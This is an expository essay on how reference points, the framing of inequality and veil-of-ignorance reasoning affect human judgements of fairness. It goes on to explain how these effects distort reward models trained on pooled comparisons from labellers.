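In the $20 experiment, people knew that the starting amounts came from a coin flip, and most of them evened out the amounts. The origins of real incomes are less obvious, and people may take the existing gaps as a guide to what is fair. Trump (2017), in *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences*, argues that the public accepts larger differences as legitimate when it believes existing differences are large. In three supporting experiments, personal experience of inequality and information about national incomes both affected which differences people considered legitimate.

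Trump's *Supplemental Information* to the article reports that both Democrats and Republicans accepted wider income gaps after receiving information about inequality. Republicans may have reacted about twice as strongly, although that estimate is uncertain.

Trump explains the results partly by system justification, a motive to see existing social arrangements as fair. A simpler process may also have contributed in the experiments that provided information, because a number people have just read can pull their next answer towards it. In either case, a survey that lists what surgeons and cleaners currently earn before asking what they should earn would probably produce wider gaps between the recommended salaries than one that asks first. Including the figures to help labellers give informed answers would also give them a reference point.

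In the $20 experiment, the status quo led choosers to protect a particular person from a loss, whereas it changed what Trump's participants considered a fair gap. If this second effect also occurs in everyday life, labellers who grew up with wide pay differences will accept wider ones than other labellers, even if they do not benefit from them.

### Having more or having less

The wording of a question can also supply a reference point without adding any facts. An advantage frame describes an inequality as some people having more ("the rich have more than the poor"), while a disadvantage frame describes the same inequality as others having less ("the poor have less than the rich"). *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage* (Malapally, Methner and colleagues, 2025) discusses one theory that readers treat the group named second as normal and the group named first as the exception.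 On this theory, the advantage frame makes wealth look like a bonus, and the disadvantage frame makes poverty look like a shortfall.

Percentages make it harder to keep the two descriptions equivalent. If a man earns $25 an hour and a woman earns $20, he earns 25 per cent more than she does, but she earns 20 per cent less than he does. Reversing the comparison correctly also changes the percentage, and some readers may respond to the change in size.

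Malapally and colleagues reviewed 71 experiments on these frames, including several from a series of five American studies of economic inequality. Four of those five studies measured attitudes, and one of the four did so in two samples.

| Participants | What they rated | Advantage frame | Disadvantage frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,384 adults in a national telephone survey | How much government should do, from 1 to 4 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
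| 272 online workers | Willingness to act, from 1 to 7 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| 75 visitors to a park in a wealthy part of New York | Willingness to act, from 1 to 7 | 3.27 | 4.26 |
| 1,780 adults from a nationally representative panel | Willingness to act, from 1 to 7 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| 1,047 online participants | Willingness to act, from 1 to 7 | 3.36 | 3.61 |

The telephone survey is the weakest test of framing because its two questions were about different goals. One asked about reducing "the gap between the rich and everyone else", while the other asked about reducing poverty. A person can want to end poverty without objecting to great wealth. People in the other samples saw an infographic with the same facts in either frame, then said how likely they were to share it on social media or attend a protest. Some of those facts concerned health, which people may regard as a special case, but the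 difference between the frames remained when the researchers left those facts out for the final sample.

The fifth study used Facebook advertisements with a headline about life expectancy. One version said that rich Americans live up to 15 years longer than poor ones, and another said that poor Americans live up to 15 years less than rich ones. In a test that reached 72,324 people, the disadvantage headline reached 623 more people than the advantage headline, a difference of nearly 3 per cent. In a repeat with 67,491 people, it reached 180 more, a difference of less than 1 per cent. These numbers depend on Facebook's private method of distributing advertisements and are weak evidence of what readers thought.

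The attitude results are all in the same direction, but the effect is small in the larger samples. In the final sample, the difference was a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Given how widely answers varied, a randomly chosen reader of the disadvantage version would express more willingness to act than a randomly chosen reader of the advantage version about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

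The effect did not differ reliably between upper-class and lower-class participants, or between liberals and conservatives. In the two largest infographic samples, people who saw the disadvantage version also judged inequality more unjust. That may explain part of their greater willingness to act, although the researchers did not separately vary how unjust the inequality seemed.

Other experiments have found advantage frames more effective at winning support for redistribution. Jun, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Chronic frames of social inequality*, describe one in which political conservatives became more supportive of taxes on the wealthy after reading that the rich make more than the poor. In other work they describe, reading about White advantage made White Americans less opposed to policies explicitly presented as lowering their group's position, but not to the same policies presented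 as helping minorities.

People may prefer a remedy that matches the description of the problem they have just read. For example, they may favour a tax on millionaires after reading that the rich have too much, but a programme for the poor after reading that the poor have too little. This could explain why studies differ on which frame has the stronger effect. However, Malapally and colleagues report that one attempt to replicate the matching effect failed.

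### Who chooses which description?

Members of advantaged groups can feel threatened when inequality is described as their advantage. Dover (2022), in *Not All Inequalities Are Created Equal*, tested this in four studies with 1,251 participants. In the first, White Americans who read about, reflected on and discussed racial inequality showed more behavioural and cardiovascular signs of threat when the material described White advantage than when it described Black disadvantage. The cardiovascular finding needs to be replicated, since Malapally and colleagues list physiological reactions among the effects that researchers have tested only once. A threatened person might deny the inequality or support action against it, so researchers cannot infer from signs of threat how someone will answer a policy question.

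In Dover's other three studies, people chose how to describe inequalities. Members of privileged groups used advantage frames less often for illegitimate inequalities than for legitimate ones, but members of underprivileged groups did not. The social position of question writers could therefore influence the wording labellers see.

Jun and colleagues found that newspapers and broadcasters have habitual ways of framing inequality. They first used a computer to analyse 18,349 newspaper articles about inequality from 2000 to 2019. In the cluster of words associated with racial inequality, "Black" was the most prominent, while "White" ranked about thirtieth. Two readers who did not know the researchers' predictions then counted the frames in 764 items from eight American news outlets. In a further study, 566 members of the public explained one kind of inequality to an imaginary person who knew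 nothing about it.

| Type of inequality | More common of the two frames | How many times as common in the news | How many times as common among the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Disadvantage | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Gender | Disadvantage | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Wealth | Advantage | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Both journalists and the public most often used neither frame for wealth and mentioned only a gap. So a question-writer who follows ordinary usage will tend to treat White people and men as the standard in questions about race and gender, but will often name no standard in questions about wealth.

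Jun and colleagues link these habits to how legitimate each inequality seems. Participants rated racial and gender inequality as less legitimate than wealth inequality, though they saw wealth inequality as fairly illegitimate too. In a final experiment, 578 people described an inequality from the viewpoint of someone who thought it either legitimate or illegitimate. Those who took the critical viewpoint used the disadvantage frame about a third more often, but the groups did not differ in how often they used the advantage frame. The experiment supports the idea that seeing an inequality as illegitimate leads people to use the disadvantage frame more, although people may write differently when imagining someone else's opinion than when expressing their own.

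Malapally and Bruckmüller (2024), in *Talking About Privilege*, offer another explanation. They find that people are more likely to use an advantage frame for inequality in good outcomes, such as promotions, than in bad ones, such as harassment. Wealth is a good outcome, so people may use advantage frames for it whether or not they consider its distribution legitimate.

If judgements of fairness affect how people describe an inequality, and descriptions affect judgements, the two effects could reinforce each other. People who regard an inequality as unfair tend to describe it as a disadvantage, and in some studies that description made readers regard it as less fair. The reverse could happen with wealth. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment reviewed by Malapally and colleagues followed people over time.

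### Which framing effects hold up?

The review covers 36 documents and 20,063 participants, not counting the Facebook users. Malapally and colleagues found the experiments too varied to combine into one average effect. They instead picked out effects that researchers had either preregistered or predicted and found in at least two studies. This standard was lenient, since the two studies could come from the same paper, but much of the evidence that met it was still mixed.

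| Possible effect of a disadvantage frame, compared with an advantage frame | Evidence | Where or for whom it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality seems larger | Fairly consistent, with one opposite result that later studies did not repeat | Gender inequality; the opposite result concerned class |
| Inequality seems less legitimate | Mixed | Class and global inequality, mainly when the gap was large |
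| More support for collective action | Supported by a preregistered test | Lower-class and upper-class participants |
| More support for particular policies | Mixed | Possibly where the policy matched the frame |
| Less collective guilt | Mixed | Advantaged groups, when inequality seemed large or illegitimate |
| Worse attitudes between groups | Mixed | Stereotypes of women and men, but not of Black and White people |
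| More attention to the disadvantaged group in explanations and remedies | Supported by preregistered tests, with one failed replication for explanations | Includes women's under-representation in leadership |

The framing of an inequality can change which remedies people consider, as well as how much they want one. Jun and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about gender inequality in leadership as either too few women or too many men. Those who read about too few women were more likely to explain the gap by women's shortcomings and to suggest changing women rather than the wider system. A labeller comparing two proposed solutions might therefore favour the one aimed at whichever group the question emphasised.

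Malapally and colleagues suggest that some contradictions arise because a frame's effect depends on the group and the kind of inequality. They also found many differences in method. Some experimenters used "privilege" and "advantage" interchangeably, and about a third portrayed the inequality as illegitimate, which alone could change the answers.

Small samples may account for much of the inconsistency. The median experiment had 177 participants. If the true effect were as small as the one in the final infographic sample, an experiment of that size would detect it at the usual 5 per cent level only about one time in six. Repeated experiments would then produce a mix of positive and null results even if everyone responded in the same way. The positive results would also tend to exaggerate the effect, since only unusually large differences would reach significance.

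About 59 per cent of the experiments took place in the United States and 25 per cent in Germany, and members of advantaged groups were over-represented. The experiments on race provide especially little evidence about how disadvantaged people respond. Nearly all the experiments measured reactions to a single message, whereas a professional labeller may read hundreds of similarly worded questions. Repetition could strengthen the effect of the wording, or the labeller could learn to ignore it.

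Malapally and colleagues conclude that neither frame is generally better at challenging or maintaining inequality, and they favour a balanced account of both sides. A question-writer therefore cannot safely assume that an advantage frame will produce more conservative answers, or apply a standard correction after using one. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Effects of the framing of wealth inequality*, a review of research since 2008, reports that raising concern about economic inequality is easier than turning that concern into a commitment to act. Answers about whether a gap is unfair may therefore be poor evidence of which policy people would support.

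How a question describes people's existing positions may affect answers more than whether it uses "more" or "less". Choosers with no money at stake were twice as likely to move nothing when the strangers knew their starting amounts. Similarly, labellers could answer a question about cutting a housing benefit differently if it mentions that the tenants have received the benefit for ten years. Leaving that detail out does not guarantee a neutral answer, because some labellers will assume that the tenants have been counting on the money and others will not.

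## What do people choose when they do not know their own position?

The veil of ignorance gives people a stake in a decision without telling them what that stake is, so someone choosing a tax rule might turn out to be the surgeon or the cleaner. Parents use a similar method when they have one child cut the cake and the other pick a slice, which gives the first child a reason to cut evenly. A different way to keep self-interest out of people's answers is to ask those with nothing to gain or lose.

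### One choice, two predictions

The philosopher John Rawls named the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from an "original position". As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* explains, they do not know their class, wealth, health or intelligence, so they cannot design rules to suit themselves. Gabriel adds that they do not know their own moral beliefs either. Rawls expected them to choose equal basic liberties, and to allow economic inequalities only if there was equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefited the least advantaged, this last requirement being what he called the difference principle. Economists usually test a simpler rule, maximin, which picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest.

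The economist John Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different answer. Let u₁ to uₙ be the utility, or wellbeing, of each of n people under some arrangement. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has an expected utility of

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is simply the group's average. Harsanyi's chooser picks the arrangement with the highest average, even if somebody does very badly under it. As Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out, not knowing who you will be does not by itself give priority to the worst-off. The result also depends on how the chooser deals with risk.

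Three of the payoffs that Hörisch (2008) offered to students in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* show where the two theories differ. The chooser is equally likely to end up in either position. Half of any money moved from the first position to the second is lost, as it might be in a costly welfare scheme.

| Option | First position | Second position | Lowest payoff | Average payoff |
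|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin picks C, while a chooser who wants the highest average payoff picks A. Harsanyi's rule maximizes average utility, which gives the same ranking as average payoff only if every unit of money matters equally. If utility is the square root of money, A has an average utility of about 1.73, B of 2.12 and C of 2, so the chooser picks B. Harsanyi's chooser can therefore accept a smaller total to protect the poorer position.

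This chooser is much harder to move all the way to C. Moving away from equality gives the first position one unit for every half unit the second loses, and only an extremely cautious person would refuse that exchange when each position is equally likely. Critics of Rawls have used this kind of argument to dismiss the difference principle as unrealistic. The argument assumes that the chooser knows the odds and cares only about their own payoff. Rawls denied the first assumption, and experiments can test the second.

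### Why did most groups choose a floor?

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report experiments with students at four universities, two American, one Canadian and one Polish. Students typically met in groups of five and discussed four principles: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average income, maximizing the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and maximizing the average while limiting the range of incomes. In most experiments, each student then received a random income from a distribution that fitted the principle the group chose. If the group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

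Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, ten chose to maximize the average, and about three in four chose to maximize the average with a floor on the lowest income. In the table above, a floor of 2 would rule out A and leave B as the best remaining option. Groups also agreed easily. Only seven failed to reach a unanimous decision when one was required, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes.

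The students mostly argued that nobody should go without food or shelter, but that people who work harder should be able to earn more. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, compare the income floor to fire insurance. A householder pays to rule out a calamity, but would not pay an unlimited amount to make the worst possible year slightly better.

Students who favoured an income floor disagreed about how high it should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, just above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as a hypothetical poverty line. In Warsaw it was about $19,700. A student from Manitoba and a student from Warsaw could therefore disagree about whether someone on $15,000 needs help.

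### Insurance or concern for others?

A floor protects the chooser as well as everyone else, so these results do not show whether the students cared about other people. Hörisch separated self-protection from concern for others with three versions of one game, played by 167 students in Mannheim. In the first, a student with 12 units decided how many to give to another student, who would receive half of the amount given. In the second, students made the same decision before chance assigned them one of the two positions. The third had the same risk but no second person, and the experimenters kept the money for the empty position. Giving up eight units would make the two positions equal, at four units each.

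| Version | Average given up, all students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows their position | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Position unknown, another person affected | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Position unknown, nobody else affected | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

Students gave up about twice as much behind the veil as when they knew their position. But they gave up almost as much when nobody else could benefit, so much of the increase looks like insurance against ending up in the worse position. For men, insurance seems to explain nearly all of the increase. Women gave up 1.3 units more when another person was involved, although only 40 women played that version. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), the published version of the paper, concludes that many people choose more equal shares partly because they value equality impartially.

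Concern for others rarely led people to choose maximin. Only 13.7 per cent of students behind the veil chose equal payoffs, the maximin choice, while 27.5 per cent kept the full 12 units in one position. Hörisch also reviews earlier experiments, whose results vary widely. In two of them, about a fifth of participants followed maximin. In a 1979 study, participants divided $3 between the better and worse scorer on a test of motor skill. Of those who knew which scorer they were, 13 per cent followed maximin, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not know. In another study, with unpaid choices, between 65 and 83 per cent followed it.

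Part of the difficulty is that losing a laboratory game does no one serious harm. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang argue that small payments are a poor test of Rawls's principle, which was meant to secure the things people need for almost any plan of life. They gave students in Taiwan a choice with the same structure as Hörisch's, with options ranging from 240 and 0 units to 80 and 80. The students then did a paid task, moving sliders on a screen to the midpoint. Showing the slider's position as a number raised the average score in practice from 5.63 sliders to 12.70.

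When everyone could see the number, 14.3 per cent chose equal shares, similar to the result in Mannheim. In another version, students could see the number only if they received at least 75 units from the division, so only equal shares guaranteed that they would see it in either position. In that version, 54.1 per cent chose equal shares.

This supports Rawls's view that people protect the worst position when being in it would mean losing something they need. It does not settle his dispute with Harsanyi, because both theories favor equal shares here. Equal shares reduced the average payment from the division by 40 units. Unequal shares carried a one-in-two chance of losing the number, which would have reduced a typical student's earnings in this version by about 230 units. A student interested only in average earnings would therefore usually have chosen equality too.

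### Saving the greater number

Other experiments have found that the veil moves people towards the largest total benefit. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), participants first imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma and said what they would selfishly want. They then judged the ordinary version. One dilemma involved pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. From behind the veil, pushing gives a five-in-six chance of survival and not pushing gives one in six. The exercise made people more likely to approve of pushing. It also led them to choose options with greater total benefits in a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a question about driverless cars.

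Doing the arithmetic could have changed participants' minds without making them more impartial. To test this, the 2019 paper included a study in which 735 people considered a driverless car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, as impartiality requires. The other group did similar arithmetic with a nine-in-ten chance. The first group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger. This is good evidence that the odds matter, but the difference between the groups may overstate the effect of impartiality, because imagining that you are probably the passenger could make you more protective of passengers.

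In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to a decision about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and either would live to 80 if treated. In the larger of two studies, participants judged whether it was acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

| Participant's age | Said yes without the veil exercise | Said yes after the veil exercise |
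|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups, even though participants knew their own age when they gave their final judgement. Only 37 people in the oldest group did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. When Huang and colleagues included those who had failed a check, that group's figure after the exercise fell from 62 to 55 per cent, still well above 33 per cent.

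We cannot tell from these dilemmas whether Rawls or Harsanyi predicted people's choices better. In the footbridge case, somebody dies either way, so the two options are equally bad under maximin. In the ventilator case, dying at 25 is a worse fate than dying at 65, so a rule that protects the worst-off could also favour the younger patient. The theories conflict only when helping the worst-off reduces the total, as it did in Hörisch's game.

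### An assistant with limited time

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested that conflict with an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, which left 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players and an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. Participants earned larger bonuses for larger harvests.

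The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow. The prioritarian principle, which helps the worst-off first, was to collect trees for the players "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". The maximization principle, which makes the group total as large as possible regardless of who benefits, was "Collect as many trees as possible". Harvesting was more productive in the dense fields, so an assistant following the maximization principle would help the players who already had the best fields. Some participants learned which field was theirs before choosing, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards.

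Study 1 used written instructions and bar charts. Study 2 repeated it with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance. In study 3, participants watched videos of the assistant following each rule, then spent a minute moving a figure around a virtual field to harvest trees. The other players were computer bots in every study, but participants were told this only in study 4. Study 5 replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so only the bar charts showed what each would do.

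| Study | People recruited | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic task | 239 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3. Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4. Other players known to be bots | 253 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5. No verbal descriptions | 235 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) | |

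An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. For example, if 40 per cent of people who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share to about 63 per cent, and 9.3 to about 86 per cent. The first study's estimate is very large but also very uncertain. The two big studies are a better guide, and they suggest an effect that is much smaller than that estimate but still substantial.

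Weidinger and colleagues interpret the fifth study as a sign that people need a verbal description of a principle to reason about it morally. That may be right, but a non-significant result with 196 usable participants is weak evidence that the effect disappeared. The wide intervals in studies 1 and 4 suggest that a study of that size would probably miss an effect like the one in studies 2 and 3 more than half the time.

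The wording could still have affected people's choices. The description of the prioritarian principle labels some players "disadvantaged" but does not label the others "advantaged". The framing experiments give some reason to expect such wording to make people more sympathetic to those who have less. Participants on both sides of the veil read the same description, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it might have had more influence on those who did not yet know which rule would benefit them.

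### Do the choices survive a new position?

Rawls hoped that people would still accept their principles once they knew their position. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The important cases were participants whose first choice had brought them the assistant's help but would now give it to someone else.

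| First choice in study 2 | Repeated it, veil group | Repeated it, group that knew its field |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian principle | 66% | 30% |
| Maximization principle | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil were more than twice as likely to keep it as those who had chosen it while knowing their field. There was no such difference for the maximization principle. The veil group as a whole was more likely to keep its choices in studies 1 and 3, but there was no significant difference in studies 4 and 5.

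The difference between 66 and 30 per cent shows that choices made behind the veil are better evidence of what people will support after their circumstances change. This is valuable to a developer even if the veil changed nobody's values. The difference does not show that the veil made people more committed to helping the worst-off. Everyone in this comparison had started in a poor field, where the prioritarian principle earned them money. Many of those who knew this in advance may have chosen the principle for the money and, unsurprisingly, dropped it when it stopped paying. Nobody in the veil group could have chosen it for that reason.

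A desire to look consistent could also have contributed, since participants answered the second question a few minutes after the first. It cannot be the whole explanation, because most people who had chosen maximization behind the veil were willing to abandon it.

### Fairness against caution

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants why they had chosen their principle. People behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often than other participants in every study except the fourth, where the difference was not quite significant. In study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard measure of fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent, and two measures of political orientation for 2.5 and 1.0 per cent.

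This comparison favours fairness more than it should. People explained their choice after making it, and a person who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair, whatever led them to do it. The risk measure came from a general questionnaire unrelated to trees. Hörisch's comparison is a stricter test because it measures caution in the same game, with the same payoffs, and caution plays a much larger role in its results.

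Study 4 also suggests that concern for others was not the only motive. Participants who knew the other players were bots, which gain nothing from a better harvest, still chose the prioritarian principle more often behind the veil. They may have wanted to insure themselves against a sparse field, or applied a habit of fairness without asking whether anyone would benefit. The second explanation has some support, because mentioning fairness still accounted for 29.8 per cent of the variation, compared with 8.9 per cent for attitudes to risk.

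### How far do the results reach?

All the participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies people for online studies. They lived in the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had already completed at least 200 studies. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, which is too little to test what people would do if the worst position meant eviction or untreated illness. Teng and colleagues' results suggest that higher stakes could increase support for the worst-off. But higher stakes could also reduce that support, because someone who will give up 50 pence for a stranger may refuse to give up a tenth of their salary.

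Participants could choose between only two principles, which is a more serious limit. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a floor combined with a high average, but the harvesting game had no such option. Someone who wanted the assistant to bring the sparsest field up to a decent harvest and then collect as many trees as possible had to choose one half of that policy. A majority behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle, but some of them may have wanted a floor. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles, along with equal benefits or equal time for everyone.

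The best principle may also depend on what the system does. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a system with wider social effects. Participants in the harvesting game chose a principle for an assistant that served a group of four and belonged to none of them. But a person who pays for their own assistant may reasonably expect it to put them first.

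There appears to be no direct repeat of the harvesting studies with people. The closest recent work, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language models playing assigned characters. Like the students, the AI groups most often chose the highest average with a floor, but they agreed on it much more uniformly. Their judgements also varied with the underlying model and the language of the character descriptions.

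Neuman suggests that language models could help approximate Rawls's chooser, because a model has no inherited wealth, class or childhood to forget. But Neuman also stresses that models reflect the texts, labellers and company policies that shaped them. The uniformity that Deck and colleagues found could come from these shared influences, so it adds little evidence about what people would choose. Using models in place of people could also hide people's disagreement about where to set a floor.

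### The baseline stays in view

Participants behind the veil in the harvesting game did not know which field was theirs, but they knew that the four fields were unequal. They decided how to share the assistant's help, but nobody asked them whether the fields should have been equal, and neither principle moved trees from a dense field to a sparse one. The starting distribution also determined who counted as disadvantaged under the prioritarian principle.

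The veil therefore stops people from using their starting position to favour themselves, but they can still judge each option by how far it departs from the existing arrangement.

Suppose the chooser is equally likely to become either of the two strangers who started with $5 and $15, and can make both amounts $10. If the chooser treats the starting amounts as reference points, the possible $5 loss outweighs the possible $5 gain in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, so the chooser leaves the amounts unchanged. If the chooser does not know the starting amounts, both payments count as gains from zero, and the chooser narrowly prefers equal shares.

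The two cases differ only in their baseline. In both, the chooser does not know which stranger they will be, and the possible final payments are the same.

This example assumes that someone who imagines being the richer stranger also imagines counting on the $15. People may not do this, but bystanders with no stake moved less money when the strangers knew their starting amounts, which suggests that many can take on another person's reference point. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) found that several of the biases behind prospect theory also affect choices about fair distribution. A direct test would vary what people behind a veil know about the starting distribution. Weidinger and colleagues told every participant about the unequal fields, so their studies cannot provide this test.

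The harvesting game may also have made the baseline unusually easy to ignore. The assistant only added trees, so players in the dense fields might miss out on help but would keep everything they could harvest themselves. Decisions about rents or taxes, by contrast, often take something from someone. If people behind a veil still give losses extra weight, they may be less willing to help the worst-off when the help comes out of another person's existing income.

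A visible baseline does not always determine what people choose. In the ventilator dilemma, the older patient had arrived first and staff were already preparing to connect the machine. This gave the patient something like a starting endowment, which the veil exercise did not hide. Most participants still thought it acceptable to treat the younger patient instead. Between a third and two-fifths did not, and some of them may have felt that the ventilator already belonged to the older patient.

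People also draw on their own lives when they reason behind a veil. Neuman observes that a wealthy person doing so still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person. One student in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment argued from the large salary they expected to earn after the age of fifty, though the experiment had nothing to do with future careers. Adaptive preferences could have a similar effect. Someone used to a cold, crowded flat might set a low minimum standard for housing without favouring either landlords or tenants.

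A developer could ask labellers to judge a rent rule as if they were equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant. This would give labellers who are landlords less reason to favour landlords. But if the question gives the current rent as $900, a labeller may still see $1,000 as a loss for the tenant and $800 as a loss for the landlord, and so choose $900.

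## What does a reward model learn from answers that depend on a reference point?

A labeller who chooses a $900 rent because it is the current rent leaves the same record as one who thinks $900 is the best rent on its merits. A reward model fitted to their answers raises the score of the $900 option equally in both cases.

This does little harm when labellers judge style, but it can matter when a reply divides something between people, recommends a policy or gives advice about money and risk. It could also matter when an AI agent acts for a user, for example by renewing an insurance policy or negotiating a lease, because the agent has to weigh the user's existing terms against new ones.

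Starting position can affect advice that doesn't look political. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. If 80 per cent of customers come from high-income families, most will say no, and training will make the chatbot mention the grant less. Most students then get slightly better advice, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

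The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's answer but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes income and the mental processes behind seemingly irrational choices, and loss aversion would be one of those processes.

### A bonus for the current option

The Californian electricity survey gives a rough idea of how large the resulting error can be. Let d be the score of the reliable package minus the score of the cheaper one, leaving aside what a household already has. Suppose that every household adds a bonus, s, to the score of its current package. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the reliable package is then

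σ(d + s) for a household with reliable service, and σ(d − s) for a household with frequent outages.

The bonus could come from loss aversion, caution, familiarity or habit. The formula captures only its size.

We find d and s by taking the natural logarithm of the odds in each group. Households ranked six packages, but we treat their first choices as if they had compared only these two, and leave out the roughly one-third who preferred another package. The result is exact only if the other four packages did not affect the odds between these two.

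In the first-choice figures from Kahneman and colleagues, 60.2 per cent of households with reliable service chose the reliable package and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper one, so d + s is ln(60.2/5.7), or 2.36. Among households with outages, 5.8 per cent chose the reliable package and 58.3 per cent chose the cheaper one, so d − s is ln(5.8/58.3), or −2.31. Half the sum of these two values is d, about 0.02, and half their difference is s, about 2.33.

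On these assumptions, the packages are almost equal in value, and the bonus accounts for nearly all of a household's preference for its current one. With a bonus of 2.33, a household would choose its current package over an equally good alternative in about 91 of 100 comparisons.

If a developer pools the answers without recording which service each household has, the reward model learns a single score gap between the services, and the size of that gap depends on the mix of households.

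| Labellers with reliable service | Answers favouring the reliable package | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | −2.31 |
| 20% | 25.5% | −1.07 |
| 50% | 50.2% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 91.4% | 2.36 |

When 80 per cent of labellers come from the reliable group, the reward model scores the reliable package 1.09 points higher. This gap accurately summarises the answers, but almost all of it comes from the developer's choice of whom to ask. Another million comparisons from the same mix of households would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards 0.02. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends partly on how the developer sampled them.

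Recruiting equal numbers from each group works here only because the packages are nearly tied. Suppose the reliable package were better by a full point and the bonus were still 2.33. About 97 per cent of households with reliable service would choose it, as would about 21 per cent of those with outages. A balanced pool would therefore choose it 59 per cent of the time, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0.35. Balancing the pool keeps the bonus from favouring either package, but the learned gap is still about two-thirds smaller than the real one.

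### Headcounts and strength of feeling

Most datasets contain more than two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, which is the average chance that an option beats another drawn at random from the set. If most labellers already have an option, their bonus for it applies against every rival, so the model can rank it first even if newcomers would rank it lower.

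The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated separate scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. The average of the groups' scores, weighted by size, favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative changed the Borda count's winner.

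When labellers' comparisons are pooled, a reward model can lose almost all information about how strongly they feel. Suppose 80 per cent of labellers mildly favour a rent rule, with a score gap of 0.5, and the other 20 per cent would lose their homes under it, with a gap of −5. Labellers would choose the rule in 49.9 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model would score it about the same as the alternative. If the loss were twice as bad, with a gap of −10, they would still choose the rule in 49.8 per cent of comparisons, because the people who would lose their homes already reject it 99 times in 100 and cannot reject it much more often. Yet the average gap across labellers would have fallen from −0.6 to −1.6.

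A pool of indifferent people would produce almost the same 50 per cent. This is why no method can recover the average score from any number of anonymous comparisons, as Shirali and colleagues show. They find that just knowing that the same person made two of the comparisons is enough for an approximate correction.

An exact correction would be possible if every type of labeller answered every comparison. But Shirali and colleagues prove that for methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), an exact correction can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the electricity survey, the two groups usually disagreed, so this correction would discard most of the answers. Training a reward model for each type avoids this waste but takes more resources.

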